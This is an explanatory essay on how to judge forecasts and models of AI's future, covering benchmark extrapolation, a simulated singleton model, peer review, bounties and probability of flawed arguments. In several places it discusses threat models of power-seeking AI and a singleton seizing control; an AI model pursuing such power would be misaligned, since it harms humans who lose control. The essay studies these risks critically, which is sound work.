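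Short series also make small accelerations hard to detect. Suppose a series has eight evenly spaced scores, and the pace of progress doubles smoothly between the first and the last. If the random scatter is about 3.4 per cent of the total rise, or about 2 points on a benchmark where scores rose by 60, a quadratic fit has only about an even chance of showing a significant acceleration at the usual 5 per cent level. A finding of no significant acceleration in such a series is therefore compatible with a doubling of the pace.

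One remedy is to combine many benchmarks of different difficulty, so that the harder ones can still measure progress once models score near the maximum on the easier ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this, and METR's estimate draws on it. The drawback is that a point on the index has no meaning outside it.

### What the proxy measures

The choice of proxy can create or hide an acceleration. Training compute is an input to AI, so it would stay on trend if developers began to get more capability from the same computers. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up at Anthropic. Langley's fit to training compute could therefore have been perfectly accurate without showing the speed-up.

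Compute affects how long existing trends can last. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that both compute and METR's time horizon grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and that compute may not keep growing that fast through 2030. In their model, spending on compute also drives progress in algorithms, so slower growth in compute means slower growth in time horizons. But the model rules out a software-only singularity by assumption, so it can't be used to argue against one.

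AI companies' revenue has no ceiling, and it has been accelerating. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the growth of the leading companies' combined revenue at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. He also explains how combined revenue can accelerate when no single company's growth is speeding up. OpenAI's revenue had been growing by three to four times a year and Anthropic's by ten. If two companies grow steadily by 3.5 and 10 times a year, and the faster one starts with a tenth of the total revenue, their combined revenue grows by 4.2 times in the first year, 5.1 in the second and 6.6 in the third. A quadratic fit would find acceleration, even though combined growth can never exceed tenfold a year.

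A subtler problem with the time horizon is that tasks don't get harder for AI at a steady rate as they take people longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30, but climbs fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A burst of growth in the time horizon may only mean that AI was passing through the range where longer tasks are hardly any harder.

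A modeller can make any rising curve straight, or bend it upward or downward, by choosing a suitable scale for the vertical axis. But if capability becomes infinite at a finite date on one scale (a singularity), it does so on every scale without an upper limit. No finite set of measurements can show such a singularity.

### Rival curves through the same points

*Singleton Attractors* compares a straight trend with a bent one. Other researchers have used METR's data on 50 per cent time horizons to ask whether the trend will level off. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, fitted an exponential curve. It acknowledged that an exponential looks very similar to the early part of a logistic curve, which rises and then levels off, and that predicting a plateau is "essentially impossible" without signs of slowing.

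If an exponential curve and a logistic curve agree in the distant past, the exponential is 3 per cent higher five doublings before the logistic's inflection point, where the logistic's growth stops accelerating. It is 12.5 per cent higher three doublings before that point, and twice as high at the point itself. Estimates of time horizons are uncertain enough to hide the first two gaps, but not the third.

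In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to data on the 15 models that were the best available at release, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison unfairly favours the logistic curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted their curve by minimising squared errors in the horizon in minutes, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. In minutes, missing a 160-minute horizon by a fifth counts 1,600 times as much as missing a 4-minute horizon by a fifth, so the most recent models largely determine the fit. With logarithms, both errors count the same. The right choice depends on whether the modeller cares about the whole history or mostly about the latest systems.

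Ge and colleagues then built a model that includes a mechanism for levelling off. They multiply two logistic curves, one for basic ability and one for reasoning, which developers began to train explicitly in 2024. The first has its inflection point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. They prove that a product of logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points can look close to exponential for a long time and must then flatten. The flattening follows from the limited number of curves, much as the explosion in Langley's model follows from A4. They acknowledge that their model has a built-in plateau unless there are significant breakthroughs.

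The simple logistic curve was wrong within a year. Its inflection point was in June 2025, and a logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at that point, so the forecast implied that time horizons would never exceed twice their June 2025 level. Nguyen and Fithian report that the horizons on METR's chart were still rising exponentially when the chart ended in May 2026. Even at the older doubling time of seven months, that trend would have tripled the horizon in those 11 months.

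The two-part model is harder to judge because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, two months after the chart ended. METR later found a faster pace at Anthropic, which is evidence against a plateau, though on a different measure. A defender could add a third logistic curve for whatever breakthrough caused the faster pace, but if defenders can add a curve whenever growth continues, the model no longer forecasts a plateau at any particular date.

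Ge and colleagues called exponential growth plausible and did not claim to have refuted it. They wanted to show that the same 15 data points support very different futures, and they were right about that even if their own curve was wrong.

### From model time to cosmic time

Unlike population and benchmark curves, Langley's model gives no dates. *Godlike Causal Eventuality* reports that a singleton emerges about 2.3 time units after an agent crosses the threshold, and proposes a unit of 10 million years for cosmic purposes. That makes 23 million years, which the post calls "cosmologically instantaneous" in a universe 13.8 billion years old.

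The time unit can be chosen freely because the growth equation leaves out a constant. The full equation is dS/dt = c·S^(1−β), where c sets how fast an agent with a capability of 1 grows. Langley sets c to 1, which makes the time unit equal to 1/c, whatever c's actual value is. An agent with all the resources, β at 0.5 and a capability of 1 takes 0.83 units to double its capability. Choosing a unit of 10 million years therefore means assuming that a civilisation at the starting level needs about 8 million years to double its capability. If capability doubled every 23 years, as the world economy does at 3 per cent growth, one unit would be about 28 years.

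| One time unit | 2.3 units | One new rival per unit means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 years | one every year |
| 28 years | 64 years | one every 28 years |
| 10 million years | 23 million years | one every 10 million years |
| 10 billion years | 23 billion years | one every 10 billion years |

In the last row, a singleton takes longer to emerge than the universe has existed. Every row uses the same mathematics, so the mathematics can't be evidence that the process is fast.

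The last column matters because Langley also ran an experiment in which new agents kept arriving at random. The established leader survived in 99 per cent of trials when 0.01 agents arrived per time unit, in 88 per cent at 0.25, in 48 per cent at 1 and in none at 6.31. With a unit of 10 million years, the leader would survive about half the time if a new civilisation appeared within range every 10 million years, and never if one appeared every 1.6 million. The choice of unit therefore affects who wins as well as how long it takes, and nobody knows the real arrival rate.

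Langley's rule also ignores distance. It has all agents draw on one pool of resources, with each agent's share responding at once to every other agent's capability. Civilisations in different galaxies can't compete like that, because nothing travels faster than light. In 23 million years, light doesn't get halfway to the Virgo Cluster, the nearest large cluster of galaxies. The post says the winner would control all reachable matter within tens of millions of years, but reaching galaxies billions of light years away would take billions of years, and other winners could emerge there in the meantime.

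Langley then uses the model to interpret the absence of visible aliens. On this view, no civilisation whose light could have reached us has crossed the threshold, or one crossed it too recently for its expansion to have reached us. Both are possible, but there may also be no threshold, or no other civilisations nearby. The absence of visible aliens doesn't favour A4 over these alternatives.

It isn't strong evidence against A4 either. Langley expects a winner to expand at close to the speed of light and to be visible everywhere, but the faster a civilisation expands, the less time distant observers have to see it before it arrives. If a civilisation set out from a billion light years away at 99 per cent of the speed of light, observers here would first see it only about 10 million years before it arrived. They would see nothing for almost the whole journey, and if it had arrived long ago,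 humans might never have evolved.

The post cites as support the grabby aliens model, which the economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues published in 2021. They suppose that some civilisations expand quickly, visibly change the space they occupy and stop new civilisations from arising there. They estimate the model's parameters partly from how early in the universe's history humans appeared and partly from the fact that nobody has seen such a civilisation. They conclude that humanity might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Langley suggests that the two models describe consecutive phases, first competition within a civilisation and then expansion.

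Combining the two models adds a definite picture of what a singleton might do after winning, because Hanson's model has distances, speeds and a timescale, which Langley's lacks. But Hanson's model offers no evidence that singletons form. Hanson and colleagues assume that civilisations expand, and their calculations would be the same if each expanding civilisation were a loose federation of rivals. It is also not much of a coincidence that both models fit an empty sky, because the empty sky is an input to Hanson's model and Langley's time unit can be set freely.

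The two also differ on the final outcome. In Hanson's model, many civilisations spread until they meet, each with between a hundred thousand and tens of millions of galaxies, whereas Langley writes that the universe ends up with a single civilisation.

### How forecasters have done

The 1960 equation predicted far too much growth, whereas recent forecasts about AI have mostly predicted too little progress. In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that nearly all were too low. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, but someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

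Todd includes himself among those who underestimated AI progress. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. His trend-based forecast for FrontierMath scores at the end of 2026 was 32 per cent, but scores had already passed that by the end of 2025.

One-year forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI compared a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. For FrontierMath, the forecast was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 and the result was 72.6. For Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the forecast was 62 and the result was 82. All three forecasts were too low, the first only slightly.

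These results deserve less weight than the number of questions suggests. If AI in general improves faster than people expect, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low, so dozens of questions may amount to one or two independent tests. The results also depend on the period. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Anyone who had scored AI forecasts in 1985 would have reached the opposite conclusion to Todd's.

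One encouraging result comes from forecasts about six years ahead. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing school essays. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later judged that the experts as a group had got the pace "just right". Longer forecasts can be unstable, however. In the same survey, two nearly identical questions produced median dates 77 years apart. Researchers asked when machines would outperform people at every task gave a median date of 2061, while others asked when machines would be able to do every job gave 2138.

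There is very little evidence about how accurate forecasts are beyond ten years. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the record for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2019 and found that most old forecasts were too vague to score or came without probabilities. It was also hard to tell how difficult the questions had been. He concluded that one could not tell from the record whether long-range forecasting works.

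The best direct test comes from Philip Tetlock and colleagues, who in 2023 scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy declined over longer periods, and it declined faster for borders. The researchers had deliberately picked subjects that change slowly to make forecasting easier, an advantage that forecasters of an intelligence explosion would not have.

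## What peer review and other outside checks catch

In *Godlike Causal Eventuality*, Langley warns readers that nobody has peer reviewed the work. In peer review, a journal or conference sends a paper to a few experts, who judge whether the argument is convincing, new and important, then recommend whether to publish it. Most reviewers are unpaid, and they rarely rerun the code or check every step of a proof.

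*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reprints the review form for the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers commented on each paper's originality, quality, clarity and significance, and gave it a score from 1 to 10. The label for the lowest score was "Trivial or wrong", so a false theorem and a true but trivial one could get the same score.

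Reviewers also rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. Only reviewers who choose 5 state that they checked the mathematics carefully, and those who choose 3 or lower state that they did not. A reviewer can therefore be "fairly confident" in recommending a paper without carefully checking its proofs. The form has no field for whether the reviewer ran the code. Authors declare on a separate checklist whether they have included their code and complete proofs, and they may answer no.

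Medical journals have tested how many errors reviewers find. In a study published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues put nine major errors into a paper and sent it to several hundred reviewers, who found 2.6 of them on average, or about 29 per cent. If every error were equally easy to spot and reviewers worked independently, three reviewers would together find about 64 per cent. If a fifth of submitted papers had a false main result, and reviewers spotted and rejected 64 per cent of those but otherwise treated all papers alike, about 8 per cent of accepted papers would have a false main result. If reviewers spotted only a tenth of the false results, the share would be about 18 per cent.

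### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 the organisers sent a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer and colleagues, who organised the 2021 conference, repeated the experiment on a larger scale and did not tell reviewers that a second copy of a paper existed.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
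| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

In 2021 the two committees both accepted 99 papers and disagreed on another 203. If they had picked the same numbers of papers at random, both would have accepted about 45, so the reviewers did better than chance. But if the conference had run its review again, about half of the accepted papers would have been different ones. The committees agreed even less about the best papers. One picked 29 for special presentation and the other picked 25, with only three in common.

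Much of the disagreement between committees has little to do with errors. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), the 2014 organisers, Cortes and Lawrence, attribute the inconsistency to the subjective part of reviewers' judgements. When the 2021 organisers showed senior reviewers the other committee's reviews, 48 per cent of the responses were that the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement.

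In other cases, one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof. The organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they considered them fatally flawed. In an ordinary year, with only one committee, those papers could have been accepted.

The 2021 experiment may somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because some authors answered only the more favourable set of reviews. But *The Review Lottery* (2026) finds similar disagreement when it simulates pairs of committees with three reviewers each, using noise estimated from reviews at another large conference, ICLR.

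These experiments measure consistency, which is different from accuracy. Two committees that both overlook the same false step count as agreeing.

Whether a paper has been published doesn't settle whether it is correct. *Science* published the 1960 population equation, whose projection failed. NeurIPS accepted Turner and colleagues' power-seeking theorems in 2021. The theorems are correct, but people still dispute what they show about real AI. No referee caught the error in Langley's claim about noise, but Langley found it and published a correction in the preprint.

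### Bounties for critics

On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project offers $100 for finding an error in *AI 2027*, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It also reports there that hundreds of people reviewed *AI 2027* before publication.

Almost none of those reviewers looked at the write-up of the timelines model, according to a team member's comment under *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. The team asked a few forecasters to review it, but mainly to estimate its parameters, and did not specifically ask about its structure. None of them raised the problems that titotal later found.

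Criticism came faster once the model was public. Within weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's round-up of reactions, Peter Johnson complained on Reddit that the model hardly responded to its starting conditions. He wrote that it would predict human-level AI within a few years even if it started from "a sloth with an abacus". titotal published a longer critique in June 2025, and the team paid each critic $500.

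*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that fixing the problems the two critics had identified, along with a few smaller improvements, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 in the time-horizon version of the model. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30. One bug accounted for nine months of the delay.

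For $1,000, the team learned of problems that hundreds of earlier readers had missed and that moved its median by more than two years. An author's immediate reaction is a poor guide to how serious a criticism is. Lifland first told titotal that the criticisms would not significantly move the team's overall median, but he later edited his reply to say that they plausibly would.

The bounty worked less well for disagreements about the model's structure. The critic titotal thought the superexponential curve had too little support, but the team now thinks it should have given that curve more weight. In a bounty programme, the authors decide which criticisms count as errors, so readers should check the rejected criticisms as well as the paid ones.

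### Commissioned reviews

Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at Open Philanthropy in 2021, divides its argument into six premises. Carlsmith gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies them to get about 5 per cent for all six. Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review a draft, choosing a few because it expected them to disagree. Carlsmith published links to twelve of the reviews, with some replies. An economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format.

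Open Philanthropy later recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for superforecasters to review the report and answer some further questions. The table shows the superforecasters' combined estimates beside Carlsmith's and those of two of the original reviewers:

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
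| People can build AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it look attractive to use | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
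| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Estimating each premise separately shows where people disagree. Thorstad's overall probability is more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and most of that difference comes from two premises. Thorstad's probability is 400 times lower for the difficulty of making AI safe and 80 times lower for humans losing power. Thorstad's review also asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, the subject of Thorstad's 2026 paper.

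Kokotajlo and another reviewer, Nate Soares, also worried that splitting a claim into many premises makes its estimated probability too low, because people don't fully imagine the earlier premises being true when they estimate the later ones. The estimates give this worry some support. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44 per cent, but his overall estimate was 65 per cent, and the superforecasters' multiply to 0.2 per cent, compared with an overall estimate of 1 per cent. Part of the superforecasters' gap may come from combining many people's answers, since the product of medians need not equal the median of the products.

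The reviewers' estimates varied widely. Soares put the overall probability above 77 per cent, nearly four million times Thorstad's figure. Carlsmith read the superforecasters' reviews and was not much moved by their arguments, although their lower numbers made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view. Reviewers like these examine whether the premises describe the real world. Their reviews can stop a reader from mistaking one person's 5 per cent for a consensus, but they can't establish which number is right.

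### Running the code again

One way to replicate a simulation is to rerun the original program, which shows that the reported output came from it. Langley made this easy by publishing the scripts, which need only Python and three common libraries. But anyone who ran the original noise script with the same settings would presumably have got the same 300 singletons in 300 runs, because the cap on capability was part of the program.

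The other way is to write a new program from the published description. This takes longer but can expose differences between the description and the code. For example, someone rebuilding the *AI 2027* model from its write-up would have got different dates from the ones the forecasters had typed in by hand.

Even someone who experiments with the original code can miss a lot. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a blogger describes exploring the *AI 2027* simulation before titotal's critique appeared. The blogger found the superexponential curve suspicious and sensibly tested the model with its probability set to about zero, but did not notice how strange the curve was or find several of the other problems. titotal found more by comparing the code with the write-up and with past data.

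### Getting opponents to work together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 came close to this. Superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that, by the end, the median expert put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent.

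The tournament also included short-range questions, so its organisers could later check some of the answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of them. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On MATH, a test of competition mathematics, the experts had given the actual result a probability of 21 per cent, and the superforecasters 9 per cent. This is evidence about who understood the pace of AI progress over a few years, but much weaker evidence about extinction, which also depends on how dangerous capable AI would be.

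The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, then tried an adversarial collaboration with 22 people. It asked them to look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about AI risk. At the end, the worried group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. The exercise therefore did little to settle who was right, but it showed that most of the disagreement was about events after 2030.

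### Publishing on a forum

Many theories about AI's future appear first on forums such as LessWrong. The main advantage is speed, since anyone can comment within hours and authors often reply in the same thread. For example, a reader of the 2026 post *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* noticed an impossible claim in its first figure, that the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had memorised a paper that came out that December. Shah and Kosoy also used a forum to point out the gap between power and optimality in Turner's early work. A conference committee might have accepted or rejected that paper without discussing what the theorem suggested about AI.

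However, forum readers choose what to examine, and most choose striking claims. The *AI 2027* team member who commented on the reviews estimated that the timelines model had taken about 5 per cent as much effort as the scenario, and was surprised that so much of the best criticism concerned the model. Other commenters replied that the early date was central to the project's presentation and impact. Much of the thread is about whether titotal should have used the word "bad" in a title, which doesn't affect whether the equations are right.

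Forum readers may also share the author's assumptions. If nearly everyone in a discussion expects AI to transform the world soon, they are less likely to ask for evidence that it will. Open Philanthropy tried to address this in 2023 with a prize contest for arguments that might change its views on AI. The contest drew 135 entries.

Forum and blog authors have no duty to reply or correct what they have published. Someone who finds only Langley's blog post, for instance, will not learn of the correction in the preprint.

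### New rules and AI reviewers

arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post papers before peer review, tightened its rules in October 2025. Its announcement, *Attention Authors* (2025), states that a journal or conference must now review and accept a computer-science survey or position paper before arXiv will consider it. 404 Media quotes arXiv's complaint that many of these papers were "little more than annotated bibliographies". The Decoder reports that many were AI-generated.

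The arXiv rule requiring peer review covers papers that review other work or argue for an opinion, but not papers that present new theorems or simulations. Most formal theories of AI's future can still appear there without peer review, so a paper's presence on arXiv doesn't show that anyone has checked its proofs.

Conferences also have a problem with reviews that appear to be partly or entirely written by AI. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that AI had substantially written or altered between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the text in reviews at several recent conferences. In late 2025 Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, classified 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. Both figures come from statistical detection methods, which make mistakes.

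An AI-written review may be better than a careless human one, but several AI-written reviews may not be independent of each other. In the earlier example, three independent reviewers who each find 29 per cent of errors together find 64 per cent. If all three paste in comments from the same AI system, they may together find only what that system finds. Two committees that relied on it would also agree more often, so an experiment like the one at NeurIPS could show that decisions had become more consistent even if they were no more accurate.

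AI systems can be very good at finding errors in mathematics, as Axiom's work on the classification of finite simple groups showed. A counterexample or a proof checker can confirm these findings, but there is no such test for whether a piece of safety research is worth doing.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well AI models do this second kind of work. They had an AI model write proposals for safety experiments. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that the researchers were strongly confident in and pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would agree on which proposal was better in 77 per cent of these pairs. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed in 60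 per cent.

Even that 60 per cent may be partly due to luck. A model guessing at random on 92 pairs would do at least as well about 4 per cent of the time, and the best of ten such models would do so about a third of the time. Baig and colleagues report that almost all the models they tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although they are among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

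The human benchmark is also uncertain. Agreement was 83 per cent on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. Before the discussions and filtering, it was only 53 per cent. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the AI models had used little computation and could not search the web. The test also measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which research will prove useful. Still, for now it gives no reason to trust an AI model's judgement of whether a theory of AI's future is important or well conceived.

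### Which question did the reviewer examine?

When someone describes a theory as peer reviewed, or as having survived public criticism, a reader should ask which of the four questions the reviewers examined. The published reviews, replies and corrections often contain the answer:

| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Does the conclusion follow from the assumptions? | A reviewer who names the steps checked, or a formal proof of the same statement |
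| Does the code solve the equations? | A second program written from the description, or a list of bugs found and fixed |
| Does the model describe real AI systems? | Objections to particular premises from people who know how developers train AI, with the author's replies |
| Does the description still hold far in the future? | Earlier forecasts by the same method, scored over a comparable period |

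A NeurIPS acceptance is some evidence on the first question, and stronger evidence if a reviewer reports having checked the proofs. titotal's critique examined the second and third questions, and Carlsmith's reviewers mostly examined the third and fourth. The reviewers could offer only their own forecasts on the fourth, because nobody has a scored record of forecasting over fifty years. If a theory's supporters can't point to any check of that kind, a reader should treat its claims about the distant future as untested, wherever the theory was published.

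## Weighing confidence in the method against confidence in the extrapolation

Langley is confident in the simulations and less so in applying them to the universe. To reach one overall judgement, a reader has to combine the two. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a rule for this. They were concerned with scientific reports that put the probability of a catastrophe at, say, one in a billion. Such a figure is really the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and the argument may contain a mistake. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

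P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A)

Of these terms, the report estimates only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe (X) if the argument is sound (A). Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. The second term is then about one in a million, which makes the overall probability about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation would be that the argument was flawed.

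### How often arguments fail

A one-in-a-thousand chance that a long argument contains a mistake is probably too optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though patients' lives can depend on getting it right. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, and audits have found errors in roughly 88 per cent of spreadsheets. These are not error rates for theories of AI's future, but together they make it hard to believe that a long argument is almost certainly free of mistakes.

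Risk analysts usually distinguish parameter uncertainty, which concerns a model's numbers, from model uncertainty, which concerns its form. Ord and colleagues object that this leaves out slips in the calculation and failures of the background theory. A modeller who tries many parameter values, or compares several models, will not notice an error that all the runs share. They therefore divide an argument into theory, model and calculation:

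| Part | Historical failure | Possible failure in Langley's case |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, before anyone knew about radioactive heating | Capability does not follow the growth equation |
| Model | Designers of a 1954 hydrogen bomb neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and it yielded 15 megatons instead of 4 to 8 | Rivals do not draw on one pool of resources |
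| Calculation | NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units | The program capped capability at 10^8 |

P(A) is then the product of three probabilities: that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate if the theory is, and that the calculation is correct. If these are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9, P(A) is 0.054. Fixing every bug in the program would raise P(A) only to 0.06, while doubling either of the first two probabilities would double it.

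Ord and colleagues tested their approach on particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. An analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the risk from one type of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw somewhere. It did contain a flaw, because it relied on the survival of planets and stars that cosmic rays constantly strike, and people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out five years after the collider started running, and their corrected argument gave an even lower risk.

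The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider had a better structure, because each argument covered the possibility that the one before it was wrong. The first argument was that any black holes the collider made would quickly decay. If they didn't decay, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have shown that charged ones were harmless. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

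The physicists published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of less than 10^−40. Suppose the whole safety case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a one in a million chance of disaster. The risk is then 10^−10, which is 10^30 times Mangano's figure. Ord and colleagues concluded that the safety report alone could not justify running the collider, because nobody had estimated the risk if the report's arguments failed. They did not conclude that the collider was dangerous.

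### Applying the rule to a singleton

The rule also lowers very high estimates, such as Langley's claim that a singleton is inevitable. In the collider cases, P(A) is close to 1, so the chance of a flaw matters only because the estimated risk is so small, but P(A) may be low for a theory of AI's distant future.

Suppose there is a 0.05 probability that Langley's model applies to the real world, including its decisive premise A4, that there is a reachable threshold. A singleton emerges with probability 0.95 if the model applies, and in some other way with probability 0.2 if it doesn't. These numbers are illustrative. The overall probability of a singleton is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.2375.

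| Change | New total | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| More simulation raises 0.95 to 0.999 | 0.2400 | 0.0025 |
| New evidence raises the 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.2750 | 0.0375 |
| New evidence raises the 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.3325 | 0.0950 |

Confidence in the method soon stops mattering. The total would be 0.19 if the simulations never produced a singleton and 0.24 if they always did, so no simulation result can move it by more than 0.05, the probability that the model applies. Four fifths of the total comes from the 0.2 estimate for worlds that the model doesn't describe.

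### Evidence about the world

Changing the 0.05 requires evidence about real AI systems. The likelihood ratio measures how much an observation should change that number. This ratio is the probability of the observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the old odds on the hypothesis by the ratio gives the new odds.

A singleton formed in all 150 cooperation trials in *Godlike Causal Eventuality*, but this is not evidence that real AI development has a threshold like Langley's. Langley wrote the threshold into the program, which would produce the same output whether or not the real world had one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds that a real threshold exists stay at 1 to 19 however many more trials Langley runs.

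Running the program can still show what the assumptions imply, so more simulation could raise the 0.95. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes simulation as this kind of conditional deduction.

A test of the decisive premise can have a ratio other than 1. Suppose researchers measure whether AI's returns to self-improvement rise as it becomes more capable. They would find a rise with probability 0.6 if the threshold exists and 0.2 if it doesn't, so the ratio is 3. Assume for simplicity that Langley's model applies whenever the threshold exists. Finding a rise would then increase the probability that the model applies from 0.05 to 0.14 and the probability of a singleton from 0.24 to 0.30. Finding no rise would lower them to 0.026 and 0.22. Langley's search for upward bends in AI data was a weaker test of this kind.

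The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, agree that severe tests are an excellent way to gain confidence in a model for "weather-like" tasks, where forecasters can compare thousands of predictions with outcomes. They doubt that anyone can construct such tests for "climate-like" tasks, which involve forecasting conditions nobody has observed. Predicting a singleton is climate-like, but some of the prediction's premises concern systems that researchers can study now.

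*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) ranks simulations by what they contribute as evidence. At the top level, which no simulation can reach, a simulation describes every mechanism and leaves no doubt that it is faithful. The paper cites the philosopher Alisa Bokulich's argument that confirming a mechanism at one level of detail raises new questions about how it works at the next. If researchers confirmed that AI speeds up AI research, they would still need to know whether the gains came from better algorithms or from faster experiments, because gains from one might run out long before gains from the other.

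### What a simulation can teach

A large gap between agents still opened when Langley removed all competition from the simulation. Langley had expected separate resources to prevent a singleton, and had listed them as a case where the result would fail. The argument, which Langley traces to Bostrom among others, is that agents that don't compete can't crowd one another out. That rules out competition as a cause of the gap, but explosive growth from unequal starts can also produce one. One run is enough to show that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premise, whether or not the model describes real AI. Langley's runs also show that a story in which one agent pulls away from its competitors is at least consistent.

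Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter. Langley did this by comparing runs with and without a threshold, and the results suggested that A4 was the premise most worth testing.

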